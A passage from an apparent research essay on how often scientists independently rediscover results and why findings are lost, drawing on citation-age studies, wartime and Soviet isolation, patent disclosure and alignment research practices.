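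The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a statistical model that can, in principle, estimate the missing total from the list itself. Imagine 1,000 possible discoveries and 1,000 successful attempts, each equally likely to hit any of the discoveries. The chance that every attempt misses a particular discovery is (999/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More generally, if scientists make each possible discovery *m* times on average, the share that they make exactly *k* times is given by the Poisson distribution:

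*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!

With a mean of 1, the shares are:

| Times made | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| Never | 36.8% |
| Once | 36.8% |
| Twice | 18.4% |
| Three times | 6.1% |
| Four or more | 1.9% |

About 26% of possible discoveries are therefore multiples. But historians can only see the 63% that somebody made, and multiples are about 42% of those.

A list of multiples is enough to estimate *m*, because in the formula the ratio of triplets to doublets is *m*/3. One triplet for every three doublets gives a mean of 1. The formula then gives the number of discoveries made only once or never.

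In 1978 Simonton reported that this model predicted almost all the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He later estimated that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, which requires a mean below about 1.1. That estimate, if correct, counts against Merton's thesis that discoveries are inevitable. Simonton concluded that luck explains the pattern better than individual genius or the spirit of the age.

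The estimate is fragile, however, because it extrapolates from the cases that somebody noticed. Simonton thought the lists might greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers. Such an undercount could make multiples look more common than they are. Suppose a complete list would contain 300 doublets and 60 triplets. The mean would be 0.6, and multiples would make up 27% of all discoveries made. If the compiler overlooked half the doublets but no triplets, the estimated mean would double to 1.2 and the estimated share of multiples would rise to 48%.

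The model also assumes that one person's success doesn't change anyone else's chances. But people often stop working on a problem once they hear that someone has solved it. In 1983 Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a version in which each success makes another less likely. Simonton replied that this effect would make the variance of the counts smaller than their mean, whereas in the lists the two were nearly equal, with the variance slightly larger.

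His reply doesn't settle the matter, because the simple model also assumes that every discovery is equally likely. If some problems attract far more people than others, the variance rises, which could hide the effect of people stopping. In 1986, Simonton ran simulations in which scientists shared news of successes and failures, and others in which the chance of success varied. They all produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. A good fit to the known multiples is therefore weak evidence about the discoveries that nobody made.

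### Surveys of scientists and protein races

A survey can include scientists whose work nobody duplicated. In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. According to *Competition in Science* (1974), more than 60% said they had been scooped at least once in their careers, meaning that another scientist had published their discovery first. About a third worried about being scooped on their current work.

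In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points to an answer in Hagstrom's survey that is more useful for estimating a rate. Of the respondents, 1.2% said that someone had already scooped their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project would be about 2.5%.

The career figures fit a purely random process less well. Clancy reports that 63% of scientists were scooped at least once and 16% more than once. In the Poisson model, 63% corresponds to an average of one scoop per career, and 26% of scientists should then have been scooped more than once. Some may have forgotten a scoop, or scientists may avoid crowded problems after being scooped once. Hagstrom's respondents also decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery, and couldn't report a rival they had never heard of.

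Structural biology has better records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit almost all of their results in the Protein Data Bank, where they usually stay confidential until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to identify teams that were racing one another. According to Clancy, they found that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 involved more than one independent team. This is probably the most trustworthy of the rates, because the records are nearly complete and confidential deposits make copying unlikely. It may not apply to fields where problems are harder to define than "find the shape of this protein".

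Hill and Stein were mainly interested in how losing a race affects a team. Scooped teams received 21% fewer citations. Kellogg Insight (2025), describing their analysis of more than 1,600 races, reports that the second team's work was almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and 24% less likely to become a highly cited "hit". But in an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein (2023) found that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Most finished duplicates in this field therefore appear in the published record, but teams that hear about a rival and give up before depositing anything do not.

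Competition also lowered the quality of research, a harm to weigh against the benefits that Merton saw in duplication. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that proteins with more apparent potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished their structures faster but did lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publication and priority. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

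### Keywords, paired citations and patents

Clancy also reviews several attempts to find repeats by computer. In 2020 Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine, the use of evolutionary theory to understand disease. They collected the technical words in papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones in papers from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

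That figure is probably too high, since it includes cases where one author used a new word in two papers. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more plausible, though this is a guess. Most of the words came from other fields, so a match usually means that two papers borrowed the same concept at about the same time, perhaps from the same lecture. A search for new words would also miss any pair of authors who gave the same idea different names.

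Also in 2020, Michaël Bikard searched for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets, reasoning that such papers share a finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The two papers in a pair had similar wording and close publication dates, and journals had often printed them back to back.

PubMed contained 29.3 million papers, or about 2,700 for every pair, but most of them may not have qualified to be counted. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full. Clancy argues that the rate is well below 3% as long as at least one paper in 100 qualifies, but at exactly one in 100 there would be 3.7 pairs for every 100 qualifying papers. At one in ten there would be 0.37. Bikard's collection is useful for studying multiple discoveries, but it doesn't give a reliable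 rate without the number of qualifying papers.

The rate seems far lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a case called an interference to decide who had been first. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%. This is a poor guide to how often people have the same idea, because inventors have a strong reason to check for existing patents before they start, and two inventions can be very similar without leading to a formal decision.

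A second count from the same patent office is about 400 times higher. Examiners cited about 14% of the 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 when they rejected a later application for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims. Clancy uses separate data on how many applications fail altogether to estimate that at most 57% of the rejections were serious enough to make the application fail. Multiplying the two figures suggests that people reinvented up to 8% of patented inventions over a decade.

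Some of those applicants may have known about the earlier patent and tried to get around it. Other inventors would have reinvented something but found it in the records and stopped. Reading earlier applications seems to have a modest effect, though. When the patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted a patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%.

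### Would somebody else have found it?

A rate of simultaneous discovery can also suggest how long science would have to wait if one discoverer gave up. Clancy considers a project that takes a year and has a 2% to 3% chance of being scooped in that time. If the researcher drops it and the yearly chance stays the same, the probability that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is:

- 0.98²⁰ = 67% at a yearly chance of 2%
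- 0.97²⁰ = 54% at a yearly chance of 3%

If the 2% to 3% risk covers a whole two-year project, the range rises to 74–82%. On these figures, most ideas would have no second discoverer for at least two decades.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of rediscovery stays constant. It could rise as more of the surrounding work gets done, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. Clancy also warns that the chance is higher for important ideas. If it is 10% a year, the probability that nobody else finds the idea within 20 years drops to 12%.

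There is good evidence that promising ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins with only one. Highly cited scientists in Hagstrom's study were more likely to report having been scooped. Patent examiners also cite valuable patents more often than others when they reject later applications.

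These differences change the overall share of ideas that are rediscovered, as well as the extremes. Suppose that 90% of ideas have a 1% yearly chance of discovery by someone else, and 10% have a 16% chance. The average chance is 2.5%. If every idea had that chance, 60% would remain unfound after 20 years. With the unequal chances, 74% would remain unfound, even though people would find 97% of the ideas that have a 16% chance.

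Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance is obvious only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Backpropagation is consistent with this, even though several people discovered it while most neural network researchers thought little of it. Control engineers, numerical analysts and circuit designers wanted the same calculation for their own purposes, so far more people had a reason to find it than the size of any one field would suggest.

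### Breakthroughs with many discoverers

Li and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this, namely that breakthroughs usually come in multiples. They begin with the disruption index, which measures how far later researchers cite a paper in place of the work it built on:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. If these are 150, 30 and 120, *D* is (150 − 30)/(150 + 30 + 120) = 0.4.

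Li and colleagues take a high *D* score to mean that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They count several papers that displace the same reference as a multiple discovery. From more than 40 million journal articles, they selected 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a *D* above 0.2, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference.

The group sizes had a long tail, meaning that a few references had been displaced by many more papers than the Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein data. Simonton's finding that the model fits Merton's list well can also be correct. With a mean of 1, the model predicts that fewer than one of Merton's 264 multiples would have six or more discoverers, so a handful of such cases would make a long tail. They would have little effect on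 how well the model predicts the much more numerous doublets and triplets.

One would also expect a long tail if some problems attract many times more researchers than others. The long tail fits Clancy's warning about important ideas, but it doesn't show that most breakthroughs are multiples. Li and colleagues count 624 multiple breakthroughs in their citation data. If these come from the 12,564 selected papers and average five papers each, they include only a quarter of those papers.

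Displacing the same reference is also weak evidence that two papers contain the same discovery, because they could replace the same old theory with incompatible new ones. To support their method, Li and colleagues show that 62% of high-scoring papers share a field label with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But a label such as "Molecular Biology" covers a wide range of findings, and the test compares each paper with its reference instead of with the other papers in its group.

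One of Li and colleagues' examples pairs Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's definitions of computation, which both built on Kurt Gödel's work. The match in content is convincing because the definitions are equivalent. Another example pairs Watson and Crick's paper on DNA with a paper by Franklin and Gosling, which displaced the same incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Li and colleagues say that Franklin and Gosling reached the double helix independently, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished results. The grouping rule doesn't test for independence, so it can group two papers even if one author had read the other's paper years before.

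### Looking for twin papers

The disruption index can also hide a real multiple when one of the two papers cites the other, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. The cited paper becomes one of the citing paper's references, so every later paper that cites both moves from *N*ᵢ to *N*ⱼ in the citing paper's score, as though it were still relying on older work.

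In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue and cited each other, which lowered their *D* scores from 0.085 and 0.80 to −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles get mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cited a similar paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, so that one citation is enough to exclude it if the cut-off is 0.2.

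Kim and colleagues developed another way to find twins. They trained a program on chains of citations to describe each paper with two lists of numbers, one for the work it built on and the other for the work that built on it. If later researchers use two papers in the same way, their second lists should be very similar. Kim and colleagues applied this to 332,518 physics papers and looked for pairs from the same year that were closest to each other, which gave 18,417 candidate pairs.

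They then checked the 80 candidate papers with more than 300 citations, and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries and 16 as false matches. In 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, so only 34, or 43% of the 80, acknowledged a discovery by an independent team. Nobody knows whether the share would be similar among less-cited papers, so the candidates can't be used to calculate a rate of simultaneous discovery. The 18,417 pairs contain exactly twice that number of papers, so no paper belongs to two pairs. A discovery made by three teams can therefore appear only as a pair, with one team missing, and the method can't test for a long tail of discoveries made by many teams.

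*The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) instead defines twins as papers from the same year that have no authors in common and share at least half of their references. Two such papers may have used the same background to answer different questions. The rule would also miss people who made the same discovery from different starting points, as the inventors of backpropagation did.

Searches based on shared citations also tend to miss rediscoveries of forgotten work. Bikard's method and that of Kim and colleagues work best when later researchers have recognised that two papers are related. Both would probably fail to match Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis with the 1986 paper in *Nature*, because hardly anyone cited the thesis.

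### Why the counts disagree

| Count | What makes two findings "the same" | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey | The scientist's own judgement | During a project | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein's proteins | Closely related proteins | Before publication | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter's keywords | The same new technical word | Same year | 5.6% of lasting new words |
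| Patent interferences | A formal decision on who was first | Overlapping claims | 0.02% of patents |
| Patent rejections | An examiner's view that a claim is not new | About a decade | Up to 8% of patents |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences in definition and period. The sample also matters, because Hill and Stein include proteins that interested hardly anyone, while Li and colleagues start with papers that already have at least 100 citations. So 3% of ordinary projects could have a twin while a much larger share of famous discoveries do.

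The count also depends on how finely people divide discoveries. *Re-inventing Willis* lists repeated discoveries in the mathematics of growth and popularity, and counts a repeat only if someone reached the same result in the same way. It therefore separates a process described by Udny Yule in 1925 from a similar one described by Herbert Simon in 1955. Each has two later rediscoveries in the list, which makes two discoveries and four repeats. Treating the two processes as the same would give one discovery and five repeats. Even under the stricter rule, almost everything in the list was rediscovered at least twice, but the list contains only cases chosen because somebody repeated them.

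### What a rate for machine learning would require

Existing methods would need changes before they could give a rate for machine learning. Li and colleagues left out conference papers because authors cite them differently, but machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences. A count would have to include those papers, and preferably preprints as well.

Preprints would at least provide good dates. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) explains that researchers accept a posting on the preprint server arXiv as a date-stamped claim to priority, and argues that posting there therefore can't get them scooped. Posting may protect credit, but two groups can still do the same work without knowing it. Researchers also post more when a field is moving quickly, in order to claim priority. A rise in near-simultaneous preprints could therefore reflect a change in posting habits rather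 than in how often people have the same idea.

To estimate the rate of rediscovery, researchers would have to take a random sample of papers, including obscure ones, and search for each paper's claimed contributions elsewhere, including in other fields and under other names. At least two people should judge each possible match independently, using a rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, one judge might count the residual network as a repeat of the highway network while another counted it as new.

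The researchers would also have to separate multiple discoveries from work that builds on an earlier paper without citing it. Asking the authors soon after publication would help, although people forget what they have read. Confidential conference submissions, including rejected papers, would be the closest equivalent to deposits in the Protein Data Bank, because they could show that two teams had finished similar work before either made it public. The researchers would need separate rates for repeats within a year, which mostly depend on how many people are working on a problem, and rediscoveries after a decade, which mostly depend on whether people can find the older work.

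If 3% of contributions were repeats, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of them, enough to place the rate between roughly 2% and 4%. But each contribution would need its own prior-art search, and at one day per search, the work would take one person more than four years.

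## Why findings are lost

A finding is lost when the people who could use it no longer know of it and can't find it, even if a record survives. Nobody can observe this directly across a whole field, so researchers have measured how much old work new papers cite and studied events that cut scientists off from one another or reconnected them. For alignment, most of the evidence is testimony from people in the field.

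### The age of citations

Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied "citational amnesia" in 71,568 papers on natural language processing (NLP). They define it as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from more than a few years back. Only experts can judge what is relevant and good, so the researchers instead measured the gap in years between a paper and each work it cites. A 2021 paper that cites works from 2020, 2018 and 2007 has citation ages of 1, 3 and 14, which average 6.

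The real average was also about 6 years, and about 62% of cited papers came from the five years before publication. The share of citations to work at least ten years old climbed to about 30% in 2014, then dropped to about 17.5% in 2021.

That drop is partly due to longer reference lists, which grew by about 42% over the same seven years. If a typical paper cited 20 works in 2014, about six of them were old. By 2021 it would have cited about 28, of which five were old. On these rough figures, the typical paper cited about one fewer old work, and most of the fall in the share of old works came from the added recent references.

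Singh and colleagues also report that the diversity of citation ages has fallen to a record low, but the formula they print for diversity gives higher scores when the ages are less diverse. It is one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of the papers' average citation ages. Two papers that both average 5 years score 1, the maximum, while two that average 2 and 8 years score 0.7. Because of this mismatch, the share of old citations is a safer measure.

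Singh and colleagues found that since about 2000, the most cited NLP papers have tended to cite more recent work, which was not true in the 1990s. They fear that newcomers will copy this habit. They also suggest a less worrying explanation, that the first papers in a new area attract many citations and have little earlier work to cite.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in NLP, machine learning, AI and 20 broad fields between 1980 and 2023, using a sample of papers from OpenAlex. NLP had the lowest average citation age, at 9.4 years, compared with 9.6 for machine learning and 14.9 for history, the highest. Wahle and colleagues also report falls from the peak of 12.8% for NLP and 5.5% for machine learning, compared with an average of 2.2% for the 20 fields. It is unclear what the first two figures measure, because the paper describes them in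 one place as falls in citation age and in another as falls in the share of citations to work over ten years old.

Their average for NLP is more than three years higher than the one in *Forgotten Knowledge*. The average evidently depends on the database, so only trends within a single database are worth comparing.

NLP researchers still cite older work from some fields. The mathematics and linguistics papers they cite are about 13 years old on average, while the engineering papers are only about four. Neglected papers can also gain attention later. For papers from the 1980s, the ranking by citations in the 1990s had almost no correlation with the ranking in the 2000s. Wahle and colleagues give the LSTM network as an example of an idea that became prominent only when computers were powerful enough for it.

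### Growing fields and familiar ideas

Younger citations don't prove that anyone has forgotten anything. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and found that the fall was not peculiar to NLP. It occurred in all four of the AI fields they studied, but not in most of the others:

| Field | Average citation age, 2013 | Average citation age, 2022 |
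|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Nguyen and Eger blame the speed of these fields rather than a bias among their members. The faster a field grows, the larger the share of its papers that are recent. Suppose output grows by a fraction *g* every year and authors, having no preference for new work, pick their citations at random from all earlier papers. The average citation age is then (1 + *g*)/*g* years, and the share of citations to work at least ten years old is 1/(1 + *g*)⁹. At 10% growth, the average is 11 years and the share is 42%. At 20% growth, they fall to 6 years and 19%.

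In this model, steady growth produces a steady citation age, so the age falls only if growth speeds up. The number of NLP preprints rose by 81% in 2014 but by only 8% in 2022, and their average citation age hardly changed after 2020. This fits Nguyen and Eger's explanation, although some of the early growth may have come from more people posting preprints rather than more people doing research.

Wahle and colleagues disagree, because NLP's citation age still fell by 10.4% after they adjusted for growth by dividing each field's citation age by the logarithm of its number of papers. But this adjustment works in the wrong direction, since it lowers the figure for a growing field. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and its citation age stays at 10 years, the adjusted figure drops by 25%. Their better argument is that growth has not always had the same effect. In computer science,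 citation age tended to rise with the number of papers between 2000 and 2010, and to fall as the number rose in the following decade. Something besides growth must have changed. Perhaps old papers had become easier to find in the first decade because they were put online. *Keeping Score* (2025) points out that citation analysis has to allow for growth, and uses "forgetting curves" to do so in a study of research on human–computer interaction. The most direct way would be to compare the age of what authors cite with the age of everything they could have cited.

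Researchers also stop citing ideas that have become widely known. People who train a network with backpropagation don't need to cite Leibniz for the chain rule, and few cite anyone for backpropagation. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". It is the opposite of losing the finding, although the discoverer can still lose credit.

Other ideas may have gone out of date. Since the 1990s, NLP papers have cited less and less work on tree-adjoining grammars, a formal theory of sentence structure. Citation counts can't show whether researchers absorbed the useful parts, found something better or forgot the work. To tell these apart, someone would have to read recent papers and check whether researchers are using the older ideas without citing them, or running into problems the older work had solved.

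### Recent figures for AI

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) gives the recent figures on citation age that are closest to alignment. A reward model is trained to score another model's outputs, usually so that training can favour those that score well. People who design metrics for evaluating machine-written text do very similar work. In papers from 2025, the average cited work was 5.0 years old in research on evaluation metrics, 3.8 in research on using language models as judges and 3.6 in research on reward models. About 62% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in papers on metrics.

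Reward-model researchers may therefore be missing lessons from the older literature on metrics. But new results also soon make their field's benchmarks irrelevant, which would lower citation ages even if everyone had read the older work.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the median citation age of industry-funded AI papers fell steadily between 2018 and 2022. It also reports less variety in citation ages. It does not establish the exact causes. None of these studies measures AI safety separately.

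Citation ages may soon be harder to interpret. According to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), language models tend to cite older work than human authors do, even when the comparison includes only works from before 2024. If researchers let models choose their references, citation ages could rise without anyone reading more old papers.

### How the First World War divided science

Natural experiments can give better evidence of why findings are lost. When war broke out in 1914, scientists in Germany and its allies lost contact with colleagues in Britain, France and later the United States, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the disruption partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals. Before the war, a German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after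 publication, but in 1917 it took about 500. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans out of most conferences, in a boycott that formally ended in 1926.

Iaria and colleagues examined the references in 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from the author's own country.

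Iaria and colleagues tested whether patriotic scientists had read enemy papers but refused to cite them. They found that citations to enemy research from before the war had not fallen disproportionately. A scientist boycotting German science would presumably have stopped citing older German papers too, so ignorance of the newer papers is the better explanation. A boycott is still possible, because a scientist can more easily leave out a rival's latest result than a classic paper on which a whole method depends.

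The two sides also began to work on different topics. The titles of enemy papers became half a standard deviation less similar to the titles of an author's own papers, compared with titles from the author's own country. According to Clancy, the gap widened every year until the war ended, then stopped growing but didn't fully close.

Losing access to foreign research also reduced scientists' output. American biochemists had relied heavily on the best research from enemy countries, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914, biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to biologists. Iaria and colleagues checked whether war work or deaths could explain such differences. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. Scientists who depended on foreign research had also not died in disproportionate numbers.

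This design isolates the effect of losing contact about as well as a historical study can. But journals, conferences and personal relations all broke down at the same time, so it can't show which loss mattered most.

### When Soviet and American mathematicians met

Soviet mathematicians spent decades in partial isolation because the authorities opened their letters, restricted their travel and controlled where they could publish. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran show how far Soviet and American research interests had diverged by the late 1980s. Soviet mathematicians published about a third as many papers as Americans overall, but 1.4 times as many on integral equations and only 6% as many on statistics.

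Isolation was one of several reasons. Soviet researchers also had less money for computers, and an American mathematician with Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it involved sensitive data. Another reason was the influence of individuals such as Andrey Kolmogorov, who built a school in Moscow that attracted talented students for decades. The United States had no equivalent in the same subjects.

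Some Soviet findings were available in English because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. If nobody at NASA had read these translations, NASA had rediscovered a finding that it could have looked up in an American library.

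Contact between American and Soviet researchers became much easier around 1990. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a visiting Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. The share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers already published before 1990 also rose, to about 40% above their previous trend.

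Those extra citations to old papers are the best sign that Americans had been missing useful work even though it was in print. But 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, and some of the increase may come from émigrés citing their own earlier papers. Borjas and Doran also found that American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped most with Soviet ones became less productive, because they now had to compete with the newcomers for jobs and attention. They found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced, so recovering lost findings can be valuable without visibly increasing the number of papers.

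### Earlier disclosure of patents

In November 2000, the United States switched to publishing patent applications after 18 months, which made it possible to test whether secrecy causes duplication. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often examiners cited a patent when they rejected a later application as obvious or not new. If secrecy does cause duplication, patents filed just after the change should have been cited in fewer of these rejections than patents filed just before it.

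Lück and colleagues compared the month after the change with the month before and found that, for patents filed only in the United States, the number of American rejections fell by between 9.9% and 13.3%. Two other comparisons gave smaller effects. One matched American and European patents on the same invention, and the other used inventions with foreign applications as a control group, since foreign patent offices already published those applications. The full range was 2.9% to 14.3%, which Clancy rounds to the 5% to 15% given earlier.

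Filing a month later is unlikely to change much about an invention, so this design isolates the effect of the disclosure rule well. A few firms rushed to beat the deadline. Nintendo, for example, filed 29 applications the day before, but dropping that day from the data made no difference. Applicants could also opt out of early publication. Lück and colleagues matched the patents of those who did with similar earlier patents and found no significant change.

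The effect is modest partly because the old system also published successful applications eventually. The result concerns earlier publication, and permanent secrecy could do more harm. It also concerns overlapping claims, which are not quite the same as duplicated research, because an inventor might have done the whole project before finding the earlier application and deciding not to file.

Clancy points out that most of the overlap remained after the change, which means much of it can't result from applications being confidential. Some inventors may have failed to find a public record.

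### Why isolation causes both duplication and divergence

In the patent results, less disclosure led to more duplication among inventors, while in the other two results, isolation led scientists to work on different things. A simple example shows how both can happen.

If two groups each solve 10 problems a year from the same list of 100, they can avoid all overlap by sharing their plans and results. If they can't communicate and choose at random, they will solve one problem in common on average, since 10 × 10/100 = 1. Isolation therefore causes one duplication, but it also leaves the other 18 solutions each known to only one group.

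The balance changes if everyone agrees on what is important. If both groups choose their 10 problems from the same list of 12, they will have at least eight in common. Competing inventors are probably closer to this case, because they want to sell similar products to the same customers.

Once research groups diverge, they tend to keep diverging, because each builds on its own solutions and trains students in its own methods. Problems that look promising to one group may then not occur to another. The wartime comparison of titles detects this drift on average, but it could miss a few exact duplicates.

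Isolated alignment groups are most likely to duplicate work on obvious questions, such as how to make a machine accept shutdown, and more likely to produce findings that nobody else has when the question is less obvious.

### Private research and forum posts

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep new results private by default. MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) calls this "nondisclosed-by-default research" and presents it as a recent decision to share less. The announcement is good evidence that the policy existed, but it can't show how many useful findings outsiders missed. MIRI also continued to share some ideas publicly. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), published four days later, mentions the new policy and links to several new public posts on alignment, including one on corrigibility.

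AI companies have their own reasons to withhold research. A method that makes a model more reliable may also be commercially valuable, and a detailed account of how a safeguard fails may help people defeat it. Published papers contain only what companies chose to release, so claims about how much they withhold rest largely on what current and former employees say.

Secrecy also makes rediscovery harder to detect. If an outside group publishes something a company had already found, the outsiders will appear to be first, and the company may never correct the record. The patent study suggests that publishing earlier would prevent some of this duplication, but its percentages don't apply to alignment, where no examiner checks each new paper against earlier work.

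Publishing on a forum solves only part of the problem. Academics in neighbouring fields may not read the posts, as happened with interpretability, and academic databases may also miss them. Nguyen and Eger used Semantic Scholar, as did Singh and colleagues. When Nguyen and Eger checked a sample of its reference lists, they found some references missing and others wrongly matched. These errors seemed less common for papers from large conferences and journals. They are likely to be more common for forum posts, so a citation study might miss a post that everyone in alignment had read. Even a forum's regular readers can miss earlier work, as the apparent rediscovery of utility indifference suggests.

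### Newcomers and unwritten knowledge

When a field grows quickly, many of its researchers weren't there for its earlier discoveries. The number of NLP preprints grew by about 47% a year between 2013 and 2022. If the number of researchers grew equally fast and nobody left, more than half of them at any time would have joined in the previous two years. Departures would raise that share and remove the people most likely to remember what earlier researchers had tried.

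Mentors in alignment often advise newcomers to start a project before reading widely. People learn a lot by attempting research, and a beginner who tries to read everything first may never begin. The risk is that the project repeats earlier work. No study has compared newcomers who read first with those who didn't, so the size of that risk is unknown. Singh and colleagues report what they call anecdotal evidence of a related attitude in NLP, where some early-career researchers apparently consider papers more than two or three years old too old to cite and therefore not worth reading.

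Some knowledge is never written down, such as which experiments are likely to fail, which results to distrust and how to get an unreliable method to work. Economists call this tacit knowledge. The writer Samo Burja includes it in what he calls "intellectual dark matter", meaning knowledge that outsiders can't see but that must exist because institutions depend on it. In the Soviet case, Americans made more use of old Soviet papers once they could talk to Soviet mathematicians, which gives some support to the idea that people learn things from personal contact that they don't learn from journals. However, this could be because the mathematicians passed on tacit knowledge or simply because they pointed out the right papers.

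For alignment, the evidence is again testimony. One experienced researcher argued that people in the field don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. According to this researcher, people who can lead research tend to follow their own intuitions in new directions. A few like-minded colleagues and good support might double a leader's speed, but other leaders rarely join in. The researcher had tried and failed to get them to work together in several ways, and considered the pattern normal for a young field.

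This is one person's impression of a few people. If it is accurate, it suggests that leading alignment researchers seldom duplicate one another's whole programmes, but that much of their work depends on a single person. When that person leaves, the papers may remain online with nobody who knows how to continue the work.

### How strong the evidence is

| Cause of loss | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
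| Loss of contact between scientists | Iaria and colleagues found an 85% relative fall in citations to recent enemy research | Strong for science around the First World War, indirect for alignment |
| Failure to read available work | Borjas and Doran found that Americans cited old Soviet papers more after 1990 | Moderate, because émigrés may explain part of the rise |
| Slow disclosure | Lück and colleagues found 2.9% to 14.3% less overlap after earlier publication | Strong for patents, but the effect is modest |
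| Preference for recent work | Singh and colleagues, Wahle and colleagues and Nguyen and Eger all found younger citations in AI fields | Strong for the trend, weak as proof that anyone lost useful findings |
| Private research | MIRI announced its own policy | Strong for the policy, with no measure of its effects |
| Work outside academic indexes | Databases miss some references, and interpretability researchers long relied on forums | Moderate for poor visibility, weak for actual loss |
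| Turnover and starting before reading | Growth figures from NLP, common advice and anecdotes | Weak |
| Unwritten know-how | Soviet and American mathematicians after 1990, and one alignment researcher's testimony | Suggestive for mathematics, weak for alignment |

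## Rediscovery by AI systems, and AI as a search tool

AI systems that do research sometimes repeat earlier work without crediting it. They can also be very good at finding earlier work when someone asks them to.

### Uncited work in OpenAI's mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model, grouped into 372 families of related problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the families for new lemmas, constructions and methods of proof. For each one, an AI system read the material, usually picked out up to three promising ideas, and compared them with the literature. Xie's examples of uncited earlier work come from six families:

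| Subject of the result | Uncited earlier work | Does the model's reasoning summary name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving charged particles (the Vlasov–Maxwell equations) | Cheverry and Ibrahim | Yes, six times |
| Disordered magnets (the Mézard–Parisi formula) | Mourrat and Panchenko, Barbier and Panchenko | Yes |
| How closely fractions can approximate π | Masser, Fischler and Nakamaye | Not reported |
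| The cost of multiplying large matrices | Alman and Li | Not reported |
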